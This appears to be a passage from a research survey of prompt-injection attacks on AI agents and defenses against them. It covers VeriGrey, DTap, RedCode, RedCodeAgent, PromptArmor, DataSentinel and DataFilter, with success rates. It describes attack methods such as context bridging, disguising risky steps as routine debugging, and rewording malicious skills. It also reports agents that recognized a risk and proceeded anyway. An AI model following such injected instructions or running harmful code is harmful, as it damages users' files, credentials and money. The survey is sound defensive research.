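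Developers who test their own agent can see more of what it does than an outside attacker can. Zhang, Kang and colleagues, from the National University of Singapore and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, built VeriGrey to use this information. It records the sequence of tools that the agent calls. If an injection fails but produces a new sequence, VeriGrey keeps it to mutate further, much as an ordinary fuzzer keeps an input that reaches a new branch of code. The injection gets one extra mutation for each of three kinds of novelty: a tool the agent hadn't called before, a new step from one tool to another, and a new sequence as a whole.

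For instance, an agent may try to follow an instruction to send a secret file but fail because it picks the wrong tool. AgentVigil would record this as an ordinary failure. VeriGrey detects the attempt and gives the list of tool calls to the model that rewrites the prompt, which can then add more precise directions.

VeriGrey also changes how the prompts develop. The rewriting model is given the user's task and presents the attacker's goal as a necessary part of it, which the researchers call context bridging. An order to read a secret file looks suspicious during a bug fix, but less so if the file is described as necessary for the fix.

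The researchers ran a separate search for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with a limit of 100 agent runs. They measured the share of the attacker's goals that the search achieved at least once, so these rates also combine many prompts. AgentVigil's code was not public, so for comparison they wrote a simpler black-box fuzzer inspired by it.

| Agent's model | Black-box fuzzer | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
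| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

The comparison is weak evidence about AgentVigil itself. AgentVigil depends heavily on its initial collection of templates, but the substitute started from a single handwritten template, mutated each seed once and kept every result.

VeriGrey's gains came mostly from context bridging. With GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 70.7% to 44.0% without context bridging and to 59.6% without feedback from tool calls. Feedback mattered most for AgentDojo's hardest goals, where removing it halved the rate from 43.3% to 21.6%. Those goals often take many steps, so feedback on how far the agent got helps the search.

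The researchers repeated the comparison with defenses in place on a third of AgentDojo's user tasks, again using GPT-4.1. Before the model reads any outside data, the tool filter defense prompts it to list the tools the task needs, then blocks the others.

| Defense | User tasks completed without attack | Black-box fuzzer | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 41.2% | 69.7% |
| Repeated request | 86.5% | 17.4% | 65.2% |
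| Markers | 81.0% | 36.4% | 67.6% |
| Classifier | 50.4% | 5.2% | 21.6% |
| Tool filter | 81.7% | 12.8% | 17.4% |

Repeating the request looked effective against a weak attack but failed against a stronger one. The classifier blocked many injections but also prevented much of the agent's legitimate work. Only the tool filter kept VeriGrey's success rate low while leaving the agent almost as useful as before.

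VeriGrey also found attacks on two products. On Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, where the attacker controlled an outside security-scanning tool, VeriGrey achieved nine of ten goals, compared with six for the black-box fuzzer. With the tool filter, VeriGrey achieved five and the fuzzer three. For the assistant OpenClaw, the researchers took ten malicious add-ons, known as skills, that security scanners had flagged in a public collection. One of the ten worked in its original form. After VeriGrey rewrote them, using at most 20 agent runs each, ten worked with Kimi K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2. One successful change presented installing a harmful package as the normal first step in using the skill. A scanner or model that recognizes the known version of a malicious skill may therefore offer little protection against a reworded one.

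### DTap and attacks that carry over

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for attacking agents in simulated applications. It extends automatic search to more kinds of applications and more places where an attacker can write. Only two of its 17 authors, Shi and Song, are at Berkeley. Its first author, Zhaorun Chen, who was also first author of AgentPoison, is at the University of Chicago and the company Virtue AI, so DTap is a collaboration with Berkeley participants rather than a Berkeley project.

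DTap simulates more than 50 environments, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Its attacker, DTap-Red, is an agent. It receives a malicious goal and a program that checks whether the goal has been reached, then chooses from more than 200 attack strategies. It can insert text into tool descriptions, skills and ordinary data, and combine several texts that look harmless but cause damage together. In one example, separate messages led an agent to change the user's emergency contact to the attacker and later send a payment to that contact.

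When an attack fails, a second model reads the record of the run and reports whether the injected text never reached the victim or the victim refused to follow it. DTap-Red can then move the text or reword it. It also keeps a memory of past successes and failures. It mostly tries new approaches at first and later relies more on those that have worked.

The researchers used DTap-Red to build a fixed benchmark. They let it make up to ten attempts per goal against a substitute victim, such as an agent running GPT-5.1, and kept the attacks that succeeded. After human review, they ran the same attacks on eight other combinations of software and model. The benchmark has 1,998 indirect cases and 1,878 direct ones, in which the user is the attacker.

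| Agent software | Model | Indirect | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% |

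Chen, Liu and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust agent under both kinds of attack, but in their table, indirect attacks succeeded less often against OpenClaw with GPT-5.5. The software around the model also matters, since GPT-5.2 was easier to attack indirectly in OpenAI's framework than in OpenClaw. Across the agents, malicious text succeeded more often in skills and tool descriptions than in emails and other data, probably because agents treat their own tools and skills as more trustworthy.

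All these rates measure how well attacks developed on one agent work on others. DTap-Red did not run a new search for each victim. When Wang and colleagues ran a new search against the repeated request, AgentVigil's success rate rose from 12% to 74%. An attacker who could practice on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 might therefore succeed far more often than 17.7% of the time.

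## Getting coding agents to run unsafe code

Unlike a model that only writes code for somebody else to run, a coding agent runs the program itself, so it may delete a file or send out a password before anyone has read the code. Execution also leaves evidence, so a researcher can inspect the machine afterwards to see whether the file is still there, much as AgentDojo's scoring programs inspect its simulated applications.

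Even a full record of the agent's actions sometimes does not show the harm. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that installs a malicious package. The record shows an installation command and a success message, but the package also sends the user's credentials to a server, and only the server's log shows that they arrived.

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that scores coding agents by what their code does. Song was the only one of its eight authors at Berkeley, and the first author was at the University of Chicago. Unlike in an indirect prompt injection, where the user is innocent, the dangerous request in RedCode comes from the user, who either is malicious or doesn't understand the code.

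### How RedCode-Exec works

The larger part of the benchmark, RedCode-Exec, has 4,050 prompts covering 25 kinds of risk.

| Domain | Scenarios | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| File system | 6 | Reading, copying or deleting sensitive system files |
| Operating system | 4 | Changing a common command so that it deletes files; stopping essential processes |
| Websites | 3 | Posting sensitive files online; downloading software from an untrusted source |
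| Cybersecurity | 3 | Weak password encryption; predictable keys |
| Program logic | 3 | No rule for unexpected input; keeping raised privileges for too long |
| Network | 2 | Flooding a server with data; faulty checks of IP addresses |
| Data processing | 2 | Loading untrusted data in a form that can run as code |
| Other | 2 | Scoring people by race or gender; running a user's input as code |

Guo, Liu and colleagues took 12 scenarios from earlier safety benchmarks and 13 from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. They wrote a short Python program for each scenario, had language models produce variations, and kept 30 per scenario after checking them by hand, for a total of 750. GPT-4 translated the programs for 20 of the scenarios into Bash, a command language for Linux, which added 600. It also wrote a brief summary and a step-by-step description in English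 for each of the 1,350 programs, which brought the total to 4,050 programs and descriptions.

Each test runs in a Docker container, an isolated environment with the files, websites and processes that the program needs. After the agent finishes, a script written for that scenario checks the result. For example, the script lists the directory if the task was to delete a file, or searches the output for a word from the file if the task was to read it. The researchers had already run every program without an agent to confirm that it worked and that the script detected its effect.

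The script assigns each test case one of three outcomes: attack success if the program had its risky effect, rejection if the agent refused, and execution failure otherwise. The attack success rate (ASR) and the rejection rate are shares of all test cases. For file deletion, the script checks the file before it looks for a refusal, so it records an attack success even if the agent deletes the file and then apologizes.

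Execution failures are hard to interpret because the benchmark scores incompetence the same as changes a user might welcome. Some agents explained the program instead of running it, or wrongly claimed that a web address was invalid. Others rewrote the program and removed the harmful part.

### What the 2024 agents refused

Guo, Liu and colleagues tested 19 combinations of model and agent software. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several open-weight models, and the software was ReAct, CodeAct or OpenCodeInterpreter. OpenCodeInterpreter, which has hard-coded restrictions on certain operations, was the safest of the three. In ReAct, stronger models generally refused more often than weaker ones.

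The agents were most cautious about requests that plainly threatened the operating system or its files. They refused most often when the program changed a common command so that it deleted files. They rarely refused to run code that was merely faulty, such as a program that generates keys from a predictable number.

The researchers consider this second result serious because an attacker could exploit the faulty code once it is in a real system. However, running a program with a missing default case in a container harms nobody, and an agent that refused such requests would be a poor programming assistant. It might be more useful for the agent to run the code and point out the flaw, but RedCode-Exec gives no credit for this. Nine of the 25 scenarios involve faulty code of this kind, so the overall success rate combines ordinary bugs with harmful actions such as deleting password files.

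*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 sets of malicious-code prompts. They separate tests of whether a model refuses a malicious request from tests of whether it writes insecure code in response to a harmless one. RedCode's faulty-code scenarios fall somewhere between the two. Young and Moody also warn against comparing refusal rates across sets, because the prompts and scoring methods differ too much.

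The agents' rejection rates depended partly on the wording of website addresses. The test websites' addresses contained words like "dangerous". When Guo, Liu and colleagues replaced those words with random characters, one OpenCodeInterpreter agent's rejection rate fell from 23% to 0.8%, although the sites' content was the same.

Agents also tended to refuse requests written as code more often than English requests for the same operation, and to refuse Python more often than Bash. The following results are for a ReAct agent using GPT-3.5 on the Python tasks. The failure rate is 100% minus the other two rates.

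| Form of the request | Attack success | Rejection | Execution failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 79.3% | 19.1% | 1.6% |
| Code with a persuasive introduction | 64.5% | 33.6% | 1.9% |
| Brief summary in English | 69.1% | 10.0% | 20.9% |
| Step-by-step description in English | 88.4% | 5.3% | 6.3% |

Guo, Liu and colleagues suggest that English requests look less risky than code because the agent still has to turn them into code. The agent refused brief summaries about half as often as code, but the attack also succeeded less often with them, because the agent had to write the program itself and often failed. Step-by-step descriptions gave it enough guidance to succeed. The persuasive introduction, meant as a jailbreak, made the agent more suspicious.

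Adding safety instructions to the system prompt helped only a little. The most detailed instructions lowered the success rate from 79.3% to 62.1% for code, and from 88.4% to 83.2% for step-by-step descriptions.

### Writing malware

RedCode-Gen, the smaller part of the benchmark, tests whether a model will write malicious software. It has 160 prompts, 20 for each of eight categories, including ransomware, spyware and viruses. Each prompt gives the first line of a Python function and a comment describing what it should do, and the model has to write the rest. Models rarely refused prompts in this format, even if they normally reject plain requests for malware.

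GPT-4 rated how fully the code carried out the description, and the VirusTotal service checked whether antivirus products recognized it as malware. The researchers tested nine models, first on their own and then as agents that could compile the code and revise it up to five times. Each cell in this selection of results gives the figure for the model alone, then the figure for the agent.

| Model | Accuracy by GPT-4's scores | Refusal | Flagged by VirusTotal |
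|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.4% → 72.5% | 19.4% → 18.1% | 3.8% → 4.4% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% → 66.9% | 13.8% → 11.3% | 4.4% → 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% → 32.5% | 87.5% → 30.6% | 0% → 1.3% |
| DeepSeekCoder | 49.4% → 79.4% | 11.3% → 1.3% | 4.4% → 4.4% |
| Claude Opus | 1.3% → 3.1% | 98.9% → 96.9% | 0% → 0% |

The agents scored higher than the models alone, but they also saw the judge's scores and comments between attempts, so part of the gain may come from learning what the judge scored highly. Guo, Liu and colleagues also report that models that were better at programming tended to write better malware, with a correlation of 0.448 between scores on RedCode-Gen and on an ordinary coding test. With only nine models, this correlation could easily be chance. One exception to the pattern was Claude Opus, which programmed well but refused nearly everything.

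RedCode-Gen uses a language model as judge because a script can't easily test open-ended malware. *Breaking the Code* (2025) uses a judge agent that also runs the generated programs in Docker. Its verdicts on whether a program ran were correct in all 50 cases the researchers checked by hand, but a program can run without errors and still not do what the attacker wanted.

### How RedCodeAgent works

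RedCode's prompts are fixed, so an agent's developers could train it to refuse them. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacking agent that revises the prompts until the target runs the harmful code. The attacker can only send requests and see the results, and the target runs code without asking a person for approval. Song was again the only Berkeley author, among nine in total.

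RedCodeAgent uses GPT-4o-mini and has three main components.

- **A memory of past successes.** Each record holds the type of risk, the steps of the attack and the attacker's reflections on why it worked. The memory starts empty and grows from one test case to the next.
- **A set of attack tools.** Four are existing jailbreaking methods, among them GCG and AutoDAN, which also served as rivals to AgentPoison. The fifth asks a language model for a different program with the same effect. If the target blocks one function for deleting files, another function may get through.
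- **Feedback from the sandbox.** After each attempt, a script checks the container and reports the outcome with a reason, such as that the file still exists.

The attacker first retrieves the three most useful records from its memory. It ranks them by

S = cos(scenario) + cos(description) − ρ · L

The two cosines compare the current type of risk and its description with those in the record. L is the length of the earlier attack in steps, and ρ is 0.02. Suppose one record has similarities of 0.90 and 0.80 and describes a 12-step attack, while another has similarities of 0.85 and 0.75 and describes a 4-step attack. Their scores are 1.46 and 1.52, so the shorter attack ranks higher.

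RedCodeAgent then tries the original request. If the target refuses or the program fails, RedCodeAgent picks a tool, rewrites the request and tries again, for up to 35 rounds. When an attack succeeds, it saves the record.

### Results against other methods

Guo, Xie and colleagues used 810 English requests from an enlarged version of RedCode-Exec with 27 scenarios. The table shows the attack success rate followed by the rejection rate.

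| Method | OpenCodeInterpreter | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 55.5% / 14.7% | 56.7% / 11.4% |
| GCG | 54.7% / 12.8% | 57.5% / 15.3% |
| AmpleGCG | 41.1% / 32.6% | 59.8% / 13.1% |
| AdvPrompter | 46.4% / 14.6% | 51.6% / 14.0% |
| AutoDAN | 29.3% / 27.7% | 51.0% / 14.7% |
| FlipAttack | 38.0% / 19.6% | 19.4% / 53.9% |
| RedCodeAgent | 72.5% / 7.5% | 75.9% / 3.0% |

Most of the jailbreaking methods did worse than the original request. They were designed to stop a model from refusing, but they often garbled the task, so the agent no longer ran the right program.

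RedCodeAgent could keep trying, so a fairer comparison is with an attacker who sends the original request and then tries GCG, AmpleGCG, AdvPrompter and AutoDAN in turn. On OpenCodeInterpreter, at least one of these five attempts worked in 68.6% of cases, compared with 72.5% for RedCodeAgent, a difference of about 31 cases. RedCodeAgent succeeded in 82 cases where all the other methods failed, which implies that at least one of them succeeded in roughly 50 cases where RedCodeAgent failed. RedCodeAgent was also somewhat faster, at 121 seconds per case against 150.

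With the test cases in random order, removing RedCodeAgent's memory lowered its success rate from 70.3% to 61.2% on OpenCodeInterpreter and from 77.8% to 68.0% on ReAct. Two protective filters hardly affected the attack. Its success rate on OpenCodeInterpreter stayed at 72.5% with LlamaFirewall and fell to 71.1% with Llama Guard 3.

The rewritten requests also worked on commercial coding assistants, raising the success rate from 62.6% to 72.7% on Cursor and from 61.0% to 69.9% on Codeium. Guo, Xie and colleagues reused prompts from the earlier experiments, so a new search on each product might have found more that worked.

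On RedCode-Gen, RedCodeAgent raised the success rate from 9.4% to 59.1% on OpenCodeInterpreter and from 65.6% to 81.5% on ReAct. GPT-4o judged these results, and the researchers counted even incomplete malicious code as a success. Human reviewers agreed with 90.5% of the successes GPT-4o marked. If the errors were spread evenly, the 59.1% would drop to about 53%. The reviewers didn't check cases marked as failures, so the number of successes the judge missed is unknown. The RedCode-Exec results don't have this problem because scripts scored them.

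### Newer coding agents

The 2024 scores are for models that few people still use. In *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran RedCode-Exec on several newer ones, including the commercial agents Codex CLI and Claude Code. Some of the results for plain requests are below, with the attack success rate first and the rejection rate second.

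| Agent | Model | Code | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | GPT-4o (2024) | 60.4% / 38.3% | 37.9% / 56.0% |
| ReAct | GPT-5.1 (2025) | 83.9% / 12.0% | 11.8% / 85.9% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.1 (2025) | 79.7% / 17.2% | 80.4% / 13.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 69.8% / 28.3% | 61.4% / 33.7% |

The commercial agents carried out most of the risky requests without any jailbreak. Refusal rates also depended heavily on the surrounding software. GPT-5.1 refused 85.9% of the English requests in ReAct but only 13.7% in Codex CLI.

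The earlier finding that agents refuse code more often than English did not hold up. Ge and colleagues report average refusal rates of 44.4% for code and 28.0% for English, but the 12 research agents in their own table average about 34% for code and 52% for English. Some commercial results may also rest on few cases. Claude Code's percentages for code are consistent with as few as 53 cases, and Codex CLI's for English with as few as 51.

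Ge and colleagues then disguised each risky operation as a routine step in testing or debugging, and revised any request that failed. The success rate rose to 96.7% for code and 100% for English on Codex CLI, and to 92.5% and 86.9% on Claude Code. With GPT-5.1 in ReAct, the rate rose from 11.8% to 40.3% for English but hardly changed for code.

There appear to be no published RedCode results for models released in 2026. *V³AST-Bench*, published in October 2026, is a similar benchmark with 212 tasks set in realistic software projects. RedCode results make it hard to tell whether an agent avoided harm through caution or incompetence. *V³AST-Bench* addresses this by pairing each risky task with a harmless version that requires the same work, and a run counts towards the safety score only if the agent can complete the harmless version. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code completed 92.0% of the harmless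 versions and caused verified harm on 20.9% of the eligible risky tasks. The harm rate isn't comparable with RedCode's rates, because the tasks are different and many of them hide the risk in the project's files. Feng, Xiong and colleagues also found that agents sometimes recognized a risk and went ahead anyway.

### Relevance to hijacked and poisoned agents

Scoring by execution works for any of these attacks, since a test can check whether a file was deleted regardless of who requested it. RedCode's success rates are harder to apply to other attacks. RedCode tests whether an agent will run harmful code when its user asks, while an injection must also get the agent to follow instructions that didn't come from its user. RedCode doesn't test poisoned memories.

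It isn't clear whether agents are more careful with instructions from a third party than with those from their user. Feng, Xiong and colleagues found that models were generally less alert to risks planted in files, search results and command output than to risky requests from the user. On the DTap benchmark, however, attacks by the user succeeded more often than indirect attacks on seven of the eight agents.

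Guo, Xie and colleagues used RedCode to test a form of prompt injection. They placed a risky request after an ordinary programming question and told the agent to ignore what came before. The rejection rate fell from 18.5% to 13.5%, but the success rate barely changed, from 54.4% to 53.3%. The question and the risky request were both in the user's message, so the test is weak evidence about instructions hidden in a web page or a file.

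Who makes the request also affects which defenses can work. A program that compares an agent's actions with the user's request may catch an injected command to delete a file, because the user never asked for it. In RedCode the user did ask, so the program doesn't catch the deletion. A restriction on which files the agent can delete applies in both cases.

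## Filtering injected instructions out of what the agent reads

Several defenses try to stop injected instructions from reaching the agent by putting a filter, usually a second language model, between the agent and its tools. The filter inspects what a tool returns, such as an email or a web page, before the agent reads it. These defenses don't change the agent's own model, so developers can use them to protect agents built on commercial models whose weights they can't access.

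*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for testing such defenses, distinguishes those that block suspicious text from those that let the agent continue its task, for example by cleaning the text. When a blocking filter flags something, the agent gives a standard refusal, so an attacker can stop its work by putting an obvious injection into a page that the task requires. A cleaning filter deletes the suspicious passage and passes on the rest.

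A filter's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean texts it flags, and its false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of contaminated texts it misses.

### Why a small false-positive rate matters

In this invented example, a company's agents read 100,000 tool results a day, of which 100 contain an injection. The filter wrongly flags 1% of the clean results and misses 1% of those with injections.

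| Tool results | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The filter raises 1,098 alarms, and only 9% of them are real. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and half of all alarms would be real.

An agent also reads many results during one task. If false alarms occur independently and p is the FPR, the chance of at least one in n clean results is

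1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an FPR of 1%, this is 9.6% for 10 results, 18.2% for 20 and 39.5% for 50.

*WARD* (2026) presents a filter for web agents and reports false alarms over 7,605 steps in 802 tasks. A rival filter, WebAgentGuard-8b, wrongly flagged 13.12% of the steps, or about 1,000, an average of more than one per task. The larger WARD filter wrongly flagged 0.25%, or about 19. The agent's performance fell by 7.88% with WebAgentGuard-8b and 0.25% with WARD. The drop with WebAgentGuard-8b is smaller than its number of false alarms suggests, perhaps because many came in the same tasks or in tasks that the agent would have failed anyway.

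The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure this loss of utility. In a small test in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), the ASR was 7.5% with both a classifier called DeBERTa and the filter PromptArmor, but utility was 40% with DeBERTa and 90% with PromptArmor.

### PromptArmor

In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use an off-the-shelf model as the filter, with no further training, and call it the guardrail model. Six of the 16 authors, including Shi and Song, are at Berkeley.

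1. The software asks the guardrail model whether a tool result contains a prompt injection.
2. If the answer is yes, the model copies out the injected text.
3. The software looks for that passage in the tool result. The model may change spaces or punctuation when it copies, so the search requires the same words in the same order but allows any characters between them.
4. The software deletes the passage and gives the rest to the agent.

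If the model changes a word while copying, the search will presumably find nothing, and the injection will stay in the text.

The researchers tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo's 629 pairs, with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model and four fixed attacks. The error rates and utility are averages over the four attacks, but a pair counts towards the ASR if any of them works. The last column applies the formula above to ten clean tool results.

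| Guardrail model | FPR | FNR | Utility under attack | ASR | Chance of a false alarm in ten results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.27% | 54.53% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 51.35% | 6.84% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 68.68% | 0.47% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 72.02% | 0.00% | 5.5% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 76.35% | 0.08% | 3.3% |

The 0.08% attack success rate for o4-mini is probably an average over the four attacks. It can't be a combined rate, because 0.08% of 629 pairs is about half a pair. The three newer models raised utility because the agent could continue with the user's task once the injection was removed. GPT-4.1 detected nearly every injection when asked to look for one, although the same injections often hijacked it when it was the agent.

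### What the GPT-3.5 tests were meant to rule out

Earlier research had suggested that simply asking a model whether a text contains an injection doesn't work. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried this with the small model Mistral-7B, which wrongly flagged 89–100% of clean texts. Shi and colleagues attribute such failures to weak models and poorly designed prompts.

They tested GPT-3.5, which could not explain the term "prompt injection", with and without a definition in the prompt. Without one, it missed 60.24% of injections, and the attack success rate was 34.50%. With a definition written by GPT-4.1, it missed 15.74%, and the attack success rate fell to 6.84%. But the false positive rate rose from 0.06% to 11.24%, and utility under attack fell from 70.07% to 51.35%.

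The wording of the prompt therefore mattered for GPT-3.5. Shi and colleagues call their prompting strategy a key innovation, but they also report that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did equally well with different prompts. The model's ability seems to matter more than the wording. The smallest open-weight Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 62.57% of clean results. When it reasoned before answering, it instead missed 75.71% of injections. The 8-billion-parameter model missed 26.59% of injections without reasoning and 15.78% with it, while the 32-billion-parameter model did almost as well as GPT-4.1.

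The researchers also used GPT-3.5 to test whether PromptArmor works only because the guardrail model has memorized AgentDojo, which is public. GPT-3.5 came out before AgentDojo and still lowered the ASR from 54.53% to 6.84%, so memorization can't be the whole explanation. It could still account for some of the newer models' advantage, so the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the beginning of each AgentDojo text and compared its continuation with the original. Only 3.5% of the continuations were similar enough to count as memorized. That makes word-for-word memorization unlikely, but GPT-4.1 could still have learned the typical phrases of well-known attacks.

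PromptArmor did much worse on PIArena, whose injected tasks fit the surrounding document, such as a false notice that the user's subscription has expired. A guardrail model may easily mistake such a notice for part of the document. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) cites an ASR of 48.0% for PromptArmor on two of PIArena's question-answering sets, against an attack that stated the injected task without any of the usual tricks.

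### DataSentinel and the known answer

Researchers at Penn State and Duke developed DataSentinel with Song, the only Berkeley author. It builds on known-answer detection, which detects injected instructions by checking whether a model follows them. The software tells a detection model to repeat a random string, called the key, and to ignore the tool result that follows. The model should repeat the key if the result is clean, but it is likely to follow an injected instruction and leave out the key. The software therefore flags any tool result for which the key is missing from the model's answer.

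*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found this method the most effective detection method then available. However, it missed injections that didn't stop the model from repeating the key.

Liu and colleagues fine-tune the detection model to be more easily distracted. They set up the training as a contest between an attacker and the detector. Let ℓ_g(k | t) be the negative logarithm of the probability that the detection model g answers the text t with the key k. The loss is small when that answer is likely. ℓ_f is the same measure for the agent's model f. The simulated attacker looks for a contaminated text x′ that maximizes

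A(x′) = −ℓ_g(k | d + x′) − α · ℓ_f(y | u + x′)

Here d is the instruction to repeat the key, u is the user's instruction, y is the output the attacker wants, and + joins two texts. A is high when the detector repeats the key and the agent carries out the attacker's task. The training then changes the detector to minimize

average of max A(x′) + β · average of ℓ_g(k | d + x)

where x is a clean text. The first term falls when the detector stops repeating the key even for the strongest attack, and the second falls when it repeats the key for clean texts. α and β are weights, both set to 1. This is called minimax training because one side minimizes what the other maximizes.

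An exact solution would take too long, so the two sides take turns for three rounds. The attacker runs GCG, the search method from the jailbreaking comparisons, for ten steps. To save time, it searches for one string to put between the clean text and the injected instruction in every example. The detector then trains for 500 steps on contaminated and clean texts.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on seven ordinary language tasks, such as spam detection and summarization. It wrongly flagged one of 700 clean texts and missed at most 7% of injections in any setting with existing attacks. Without the training, known-answer detection wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of injections.

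Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, object that the key isn't really secret, because although an attacker can't guess it, it is in the same input as the attacker's text. The detection model has learned to follow instructions in that text, so the text can influence whether the model repeats the key. Training makes the detector less likely to overlook an injection but more likely to obey one written to evade it.

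In their tests, DataSentinel caught fewer than 13% of such texts for six of seven types of injected task. It caught 53.5% when the task was summarization, the only type used in its training. Liu and colleagues had earlier tried two handwritten attacks based on a similar idea, and DataSentinel caught almost every instance, so its success evidently depended on the attacks' wording.

### DataFilter

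In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a model to remove injected text from tool results. Three of the five authors, including Wagner, are at Berkeley, and the other two are at KACST, a Saudi research institution.

DataFilter receives the user's request along with the tool result and keeps instructions relevant to that request, so that it doesn't delete harmless ones such as the to-do list in the email example. An early version that didn't receive the request stopped every attack on AgentDojo but also removed many harmless instructions.

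The researchers built the training data from 19,000 examples in Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and texts. They included each example once unchanged, to teach the filter to leave clean text alone, and three more times with an instruction from another example added. They put 20% of these injections at the start of the text, 20% at the end and the rest in between. For an instruction u, a text x and its clean version x*, the training minimizes

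−log p(x* | u, x)

where p is the probability that the filter returns exactly the clean text.

Early versions of DataFilter sometimes invented an ending for the text after deleting an injection. The researchers therefore shortened or emptied the clean text in 35% of the attacked examples to teach the filter to stop where the text ends. Many tools return data in JSON, a structured format that a single misplaced character can break, so DataFilter cleans each field separately and then reassembles the structure.

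### How the filters compare

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested all three filters on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another agent benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. They also used SEP, a set of ordinary text tasks, with Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the ASR of the most successful fixed attack on each benchmark.

| Filter | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | SEP | AgentDojo utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
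| None | 42.5% | 38.6% | 95.0% | 81.4% |
| DataSentinel | 36.7% | 37.0% | 25.6% | 36.6% |
| PromptArmor | 2.5% | 11.2% | 58.5% | 72.2% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 79.4% |

PromptArmor performed worst against an attack that imitates several turns of conversation before giving its instruction. Shi and colleagues, who developed PromptArmor, hadn't released their code, so the researchers testing it wrote their own version, with GPT-4.1 as the guardrail model and a modified prompt. That may put PromptArmor at a disadvantage. The drop in utility they measured is still useful evidence, because Shi and colleagues didn't report its utility when there is no attack.

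The results for DataSentinel conflict. Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute its low utility to a high false positive rate, while Shi and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.10% on AgentDojo, with a false negative rate of 48.78%. The 36.6% utility is also odd because utility rose to 63.0% under one of the attacks, and adding injections shouldn't reduce false alarms. But both teams found that DataSentinel stopped few attacks on AgentDojo, so its near-perfect results on short language tasks did not carry over to agents.

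The ranking also changes with the benchmark. *PISmith* (2026) reports averages over 13 benchmarks. Two fixed attacks succeeded 12–26% of the time against DataSentinel, 22–37% against DataFilter and 50–58% against PromptArmor, and attacks optimized against the filters succeeded more often. Without an attack, DataSentinel reduced utility by 19 points and DataFilter by 11, while PromptArmor did not reduce it.

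The filters also differ in what they require and what they cost:

| | PromptArmor | DataSentinel | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter model | A capable general model | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned |
| User's request | Can use it | Doesn't use it | Needs a short version |
| When it finds an injection | Deletes the passage | Flags the whole text | Deletes the passage |
| Training | None | About 3 hours on one GPU | 300 steps on two GPUs |
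| Running cost | At least one extra model call per result | About 1.6 seconds per text | Under 0.6 seconds and $0.0005 per task |

The figures for DataFilter are estimates from published prices and speeds. Shi and colleagues give no running costs, but a large guardrail model that reads every tool result will probably be the most expensive of the three. DataFilter works poorly with long user messages, so developers have to extract the actual request first.

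Each filter also misses different texts. PromptArmor depends on the guardrail model recognizing an injection, so one written in an unfamiliar style may get through. DataFilter misses some injections that pose as a necessary step in the user's task, much like those VeriGrey writes. DataSentinel looks for any instruction that distracts the detector, so it may flag the harmless to-do list and miss an attack that contains no instruction. When the user asked whether a text was positive or negative and the attacker only wanted to change the answer, DataSentinel missed 87% of optimized attacks.

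Attacks without instructions are a problem for the other filters too. Geng and colleagues point out that an injection can turn into plain disinformation when the attacker's task matches the user's. If a user asks an agent for a product's price, an attacker who can edit the page only has to change the number.

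## Training models to ignore instructions in data

A filter does not change the agent's model, so an injection that gets past the filter can still mislead it. David Wagner's group at Berkeley, partly with researchers at Meta, has instead trained models to follow instructions in one part of their input and ignore them in another. This requires access to the weights, so only the owner of a closed model can train it this way. Once trained, the model takes no more compute to run than before. Wagner is an author of all five papers in this line of work, and Sizhe Chen (not the Chen of AgentPoison) is first author of four.

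### StruQ and its reserved delimiters

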